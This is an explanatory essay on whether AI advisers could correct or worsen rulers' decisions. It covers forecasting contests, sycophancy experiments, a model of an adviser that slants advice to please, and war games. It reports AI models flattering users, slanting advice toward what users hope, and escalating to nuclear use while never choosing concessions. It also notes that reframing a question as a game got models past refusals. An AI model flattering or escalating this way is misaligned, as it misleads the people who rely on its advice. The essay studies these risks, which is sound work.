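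The companies' rules are not laws, either. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, contrasts Anthropic's document with a political constitution, which limits a ruler's power to protect the people he governs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because circumstances will change and the company will find mistakes. He is probably right, but a document that is easy to amend is also easy for Anthropic to weaken, by choice or under pressure from a government.

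An AI model that always refused to help someone seize power would still not prevent many bad decisions. Neither Erdoğan's interest-rate cuts nor the Argentine junta's order to land on the Falklands was in itself a seizure of power. A model might have refused to help purge Peng Dehuai but still have calculated the grain quotas. It also could not dismiss a leader after a lost war, which is the restraint that Weeks's theory depends on. If it had that power, people would need a way to restrain the model.

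## AI as the ruler's adviser

Even an AI with no power to remove a ruler might tell him the truth. Subordinates misled several of the rulers discussed earlier: Chinese officials invented harvest figures, Iraqi scientists hid delays in the nuclear programme, and Russia's security service told the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome a new government. An AI adviser might correct such reports or make them more convincing.

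### An adviser with nothing to fear

An AI model has no job or life to lose by predicting defeat, and it can get information without relying on officials who have reasons to distort it. A model could have estimated China's 1958 harvest from satellite images of the fields. In Iraq, a model with access to every purchase order and test result might have shown by 1987 that the nuclear scientists would miss their deadline.

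AI can now also forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 0.26 points per question that summer, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had trailed by 20 points a year earlier.

For a yes/no question, the score is

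100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave it)

If the professionals gave an event a 70 percent chance and it then happened, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means 69.8 percent. According to *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots could not simply copy them. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had an hour and a half.

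The best human forecasters still have an edge over any single system, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. A ruler who bought the wrong AI could also get much worse forecasts, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

Other comparisons also suggest that AI can forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people with exceptional forecasting records, though the institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and the paper extrapolates from them. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the answers to about fifty questions a season, including whether the United States will attack Iran. An AI came third in the spring of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters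 Are Here*, and AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such contests use short-term questions, and that an AI relying on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for war. A ruler who is secretly planning an invasion has no market to consult. He also wants to know what would happen if he attacked, and nobody can score forecasts about attacks that never take place. The contests are therefore only indirect evidence that AI could have judged whether Ukraine's army would hold Kyiv. But human experts judged that badly, so an AI could match them without being very good.

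### Repression spoils the data

People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the ruler doesn't know what they think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) points out that this is why some dictatorships run opinion polls that only officials may read. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that AI has the same problem because it learns from what people say and do. He calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*.

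Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately AI could censor. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal their real preferences. More data did not easily fix this.

More data may not help when people hide their views. Suppose 40 percent of the public opposes a war, but three in four opponents pretend to support it. A poll of a thousand people will find about 10 percent opposed, give or take two points. A poll of a million will also find about 10 percent, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, so the wrong answer will look more certain. If a defeat then made people less afraid to speak, measured opposition could jump from 10 to 40 percent without anyone changing their mind.

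Yang's evidence measures how well AI recognises posts that a censor would delete, which is a different task from advising a ruler. Some behaviour is also harder to fake than opinions. When Turks moved their savings into dollars, their transactions showed what they thought of the lira, whatever they told pollsters.

Governments can also use foreign data to reduce the problem. Yang found that material from freer countries makes AI better at censorship, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that governments might use posts from X or Facebook in this way. A ruler deciding whether to invade mostly needs to know about another country, where people may speak freely. In 2022, for example, Ukrainians could tell pollsters that they would resist. Yang's dilemma is therefore a stronger reason to doubt AI's assessments of a ruler's own people than its assessments of an enemy.

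In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. In a democracy, people can protest when a biased algorithm treats them badly, which draws attention to the problem. Under a dictatorship, the bias may stay hidden, especially from the people at the top. Suppose a planning model learns from inflated harvest reports and sets high grain quotas. If officials then report harvests that match the quotas, and the model learns from those reports too, the new reports will seem to confirm the old ones even though nobody has measured the grain.

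Their essay came out before ChatGPT. Many chatbots are now trained on text from all over the world, so one government's false statistics influence them less. The loop could still form if a ruler gave a model only his own government's records, or had his engineers build one that repeated the official version.

### Experiments on flattery

AI models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng et al. (2026) found that when users asked for personal advice, models endorsed the users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did.

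An earlier version of that work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, 804 people read about an invented dispute and then saw either a flattering or a more balanced AI response. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering AI became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more willing to use the AI again.

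Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their choice, some then talked to an ordinary AI, some talked to one instructed to flatter them more, and some didn't talk to an AI.

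The ordinary AI made 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. More than four-fifths of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. A more flattering AI weakened the effect but did not leave people significantly further apart than having no AI.

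The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no advice. Flattering advice can be worse than less flattering advice and still be better than none. Neither study compared AI with a group of human advisers, which is usually a ruler's alternative to AI.

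Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it. This may be too optimistic when the user is in a dispute. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with an AI. A label warning that the AI might validate them when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably reduce its effect on their belief that they were right.

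Findings also differ on whether people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering model less useful and less enjoyable. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of personal dilemmas, most participants chose the flattering AI because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. Saddam's complaint that Kuwait was ungrateful and plotting against him resembles a personal quarrel more than an investment decision, so the second, less reassuring study may be the better guide to rulers like him.

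An AI can also mislead a ruler without telling him anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that even a rational user becomes overconfident if an AI picks examples that fit his beliefs and he treats them as a fair sample.

Suppose a ruler thinks there is an even chance that a neighbour's people would welcome his troops. If they would welcome them, 70 percent of the available reports are favourable; if not, 30 percent are. Three favourable reports chosen at random should raise his estimate to 93 percent. But an AI that searches for favourable reports will find three in either case, so its three reports should leave his estimate at 50 percent. If he doesn't know how the AI chose them, he will wrongly raise his estimate to 93 percent, even though every report is genuine.

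### A model of an adviser that wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI that flatters its user. The AI has better information than the user about some fact that affects his choice, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user thinks he is. It therefore slants its advice towards what he would like to believe. Nobody bribes the AI, whereas the adviser in Egorov and Sonin's earlier model might betray the ruler for a bribe.

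In Egorov and Sonin's account, even sophisticated users can learn less from an AI that tries to please them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the true chance that a neighbour will fight back is either 40 or 80 percent, and the user hopes that it is 20. An AI that reports the midpoint between the truth and his hope will answer 30 or 50. A user who doesn't expect the tilt will believe that answer, while one who expects it can work out the true figure. But the two possible answers are now only 20 points apart instead of 40, so if the wording is vague and he misreads it, his estimate of the true chance will be off by twice as much.

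The distortion is smallest when people already believe what they would like to believe, because the AI gains little by reassuring them. It is worst when their hopes and beliefs differ. Egorov explains in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* that people in this position who are also unsure of the truth are probably the most likely to ask an AI.

Egorov and Sonin wrote about people seeking political advice, but much of the logic applies to rulers. Putin seems to have wanted and expected a quick victory, so under their model an AI would have been fairly straightforward with him. In October 1990 Saddam wanted to keep Kuwait but thought the chance of war was about even. Under the model, the AI would mislead a user like him most, although honest advice is also most likely to sway an undecided ruler.

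The model also predicts that better-informed people get better advice. A ruler whose officials tell him the truth would therefore get more from an AI than one whose officials lie, which counts against the hope that AI can replace honest officials.

A ruler has a stronger reason than a voter to demand accurate information about foreign countries. He may lose a war if he is wrong, whereas a voter loses almost nothing because one vote rarely decides an election. The ruler's reason is weaker if other people bear the losses.

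A ruler may also influence how strongly the AI is inclined to please him. Egorov and Sonin take that inclination as given, but a dictator can dismiss the engineers who build his system and hire others. Although the AI has nothing to fear from him, its engineers do, and they may train it to be agreeable for the same reasons officials hide bad news.

The model provides a way to test an adviser without knowing the right answer. A researcher can ask an AI the same question while separately varying what the user claims to believe and what he claims to want. From the changes in its answers, the researcher can estimate how far the AI responds to the facts. A ruler who wanted the truth could have someone run this test on his own system.

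### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models make decisions in imaginary wars. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

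Payne's experiment had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides acted at the same time. Each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random "accident" occasionally made an action more extreme than the one chosen.

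| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 percent is a single game. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum.

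The framing of the crisis made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But a ruler who describes his situation as a last chance might get more aggressive advice without realising that his wording had influenced it.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Saddam's best move in January 1991 was to withdraw from Kuwait, and an adviser that never recommended retreat would have been no use to him.

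The models' forecasts could also fail at the worst moment. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened, and predicted that it would launch a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead.

These results are out of date, because all three companies have since released much newer models. They are also weak evidence of how often the tested models would have recommended nuclear weapons to a real president, because the models were playing leaders in a game that someone had to win and in which nobody could die. Human players might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game, and Payne's experiment included no human players for comparison.

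How researchers ask the question can also change the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. In that game only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins outright, so a launch may show only that the model understood the rules.

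Simulations cannot establish how likely an AI adviser is to cause a war, partly because that depends on what the ruler does with its advice. They are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as a tendency to refuse concessions or overreact to deadlines, which developers can then test for in newer models.

### Would a candid forecast have changed the decision?

In the first section's example, the flattered ruler put his chance of winning at 60 percent when it was really 40, and he needed at least 46 to attack. An accurate forecast of 40 percent would stop him if he fully believed it. But if he averaged it with his own estimate, he would get 50 percent and still attack. He has to give the forecast about 70 percent of the weight before he changes his mind. If punishment is unlikely, even fully accepting the forecast makes no difference, because a 26 percent chance is enough for him.

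Mao in 1958 is the best example of a ruler who lacked accurate information. An AI adviser, like a free press, would have helped him most then. In 1959 it could have repeated Peng Dehuai's warning without fear, but Mao could have ignored it as easily as he ignored Peng.

Saddam and Erdoğan had plenty of warnings. In 1990 Saddam wanted only news from his intelligence services and did the analysis himself. A ruler like that would probably use AI to summarise the news. Another accurate forecast of inflation would have added little to what Erdoğan already knew.

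Putin's case is harder to judge. An AI that read the FSB's surveys directly might have noticed that half of Ukrainians thought their army could repel an attack. But it would also have read Western analysts who expected Kyiv to fall, and might have agreed with them. It would have been more likely to warn him that Ukraine would be hard to occupy, as some of those analysts did, but that might have changed only his plan for the invasion.

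Argentina's junta might have gained the most from an AI adviser. An AI on a secure computer could have questioned the assumption that Britain would not fight, without telling anyone outside the group. Secrecy kept most experts out of the planning, as it did in Iraq in 1990 and Russia in 2022, so challenging a plan without breaking secrecy may be one of the most useful things an AI adviser could do. The junta might still have ignored the AI, as it ignored Reagan's warning.

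Accurate advice can also lead to war. If the hypothetical ruler believed he had a 40 percent chance of winning when the true figure was 55 percent, an accurate forecast would persuade him to attack. Good advice should help rulers avoid wars they would lose, but it would also show them which neighbours they could defeat.

Joanna Bryson, who writes about AI and politics, was asked how to tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant is still in control. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) she answers that the more important a leader's decisions are, the more they need to be part of a network that "holds that power to account". A private AI adviser could weaken this accountability. A ruler who can get a second opinion from a machine has less reason to tell his ministers that he is planning an invasion, which could leave them no chance to object beforehand.
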